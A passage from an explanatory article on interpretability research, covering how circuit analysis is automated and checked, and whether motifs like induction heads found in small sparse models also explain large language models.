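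Programs already do much of the routine work, such as searching for circuits and describing single weights. AI systems have also begun to help with the research. Zhang used Claude to code, run and monitor the experiments on pruned vision transformers and to check the paper for consistency. The researchers designed the study and decided what to claim.

Deciding whether an explanation is right is harder to automate. Two language models could both accept the same plausible but wrong label, so their agreement isn't enough to show that a label is right. Success rates for describing single weights also depended heavily on the choice of language model. A safer approach is to let a language model propose explanations and then test what they predict, as Gao and colleagues did when they used their bracket circuit to find inputs that fool the model. These tests still take computation, but their results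 don't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds.

### Will small models teach us about large ones?

Even with automation, researchers may never be able to study every part of a frontier model. In that case, small models would be most useful if they contain motifs, or common ways of arranging a computation, that also appear in large ones. Gao and colleagues think this is plausible, and hope researchers could use a catalogue of motifs from sparse models to decide what to look for in frontier models.

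Some evidence supports this view. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several image networks with different designs. In language models, a well-known motif is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later says "Ada", an induction head can predict "Lovelace". Researchers have used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a toy transformer, and Cao and colleagues found components for the same behaviour in GPT-2 Small. Dense models also showed the bracket circuit's weakness on long lists.

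Gao and colleagues also report that the tokens their sparse model finds hard to predict are largely the same ones that are hard for a dense model. The correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weaker evidence, because some tokens, such as a name that appears for the first time, are hard for almost any model to predict, however it works inside.

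However, large models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* states in a footnote that one must first accept that networks beyond toy size have true underlying mechanisms. Small networks give some reason for doubt. Networks trained on the same modular arithmetic can learn different algorithms, and ARC has not fully explained a network with only 432 weights. The tasks in circuit studies are also easier than most, since researchers choose ones with a clear rule. Judging whether an essay is persuasive may depend on thousands of weak clues that don't reduce to a rule.

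Large models also memorise many facts. No short explanation can contain them all, just as no short formula can generate a telephone directory. A complete explanation would be enormous, although its size wouldn't make each fact hard to trace.

The two views are partly compatible. Motifs might explain how a model finds and moves information, but not the many specific things it does with that information. How much this matters depends on the goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a model, from a pragmatic kind that aims to help with particular safety tasks. A few reliable motifs could be useful for the pragmatic kind even if complete understanding is impossible.

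A fair test would be to describe a motif in a small model, predict where it should appear in a much larger one and what removing it should do, and only then check the larger model. Researchers would also need to measure how much of the larger model's behaviour such motifs explain. Even if every language model had an induction head, that motif might explain only a small part of what those models can do.
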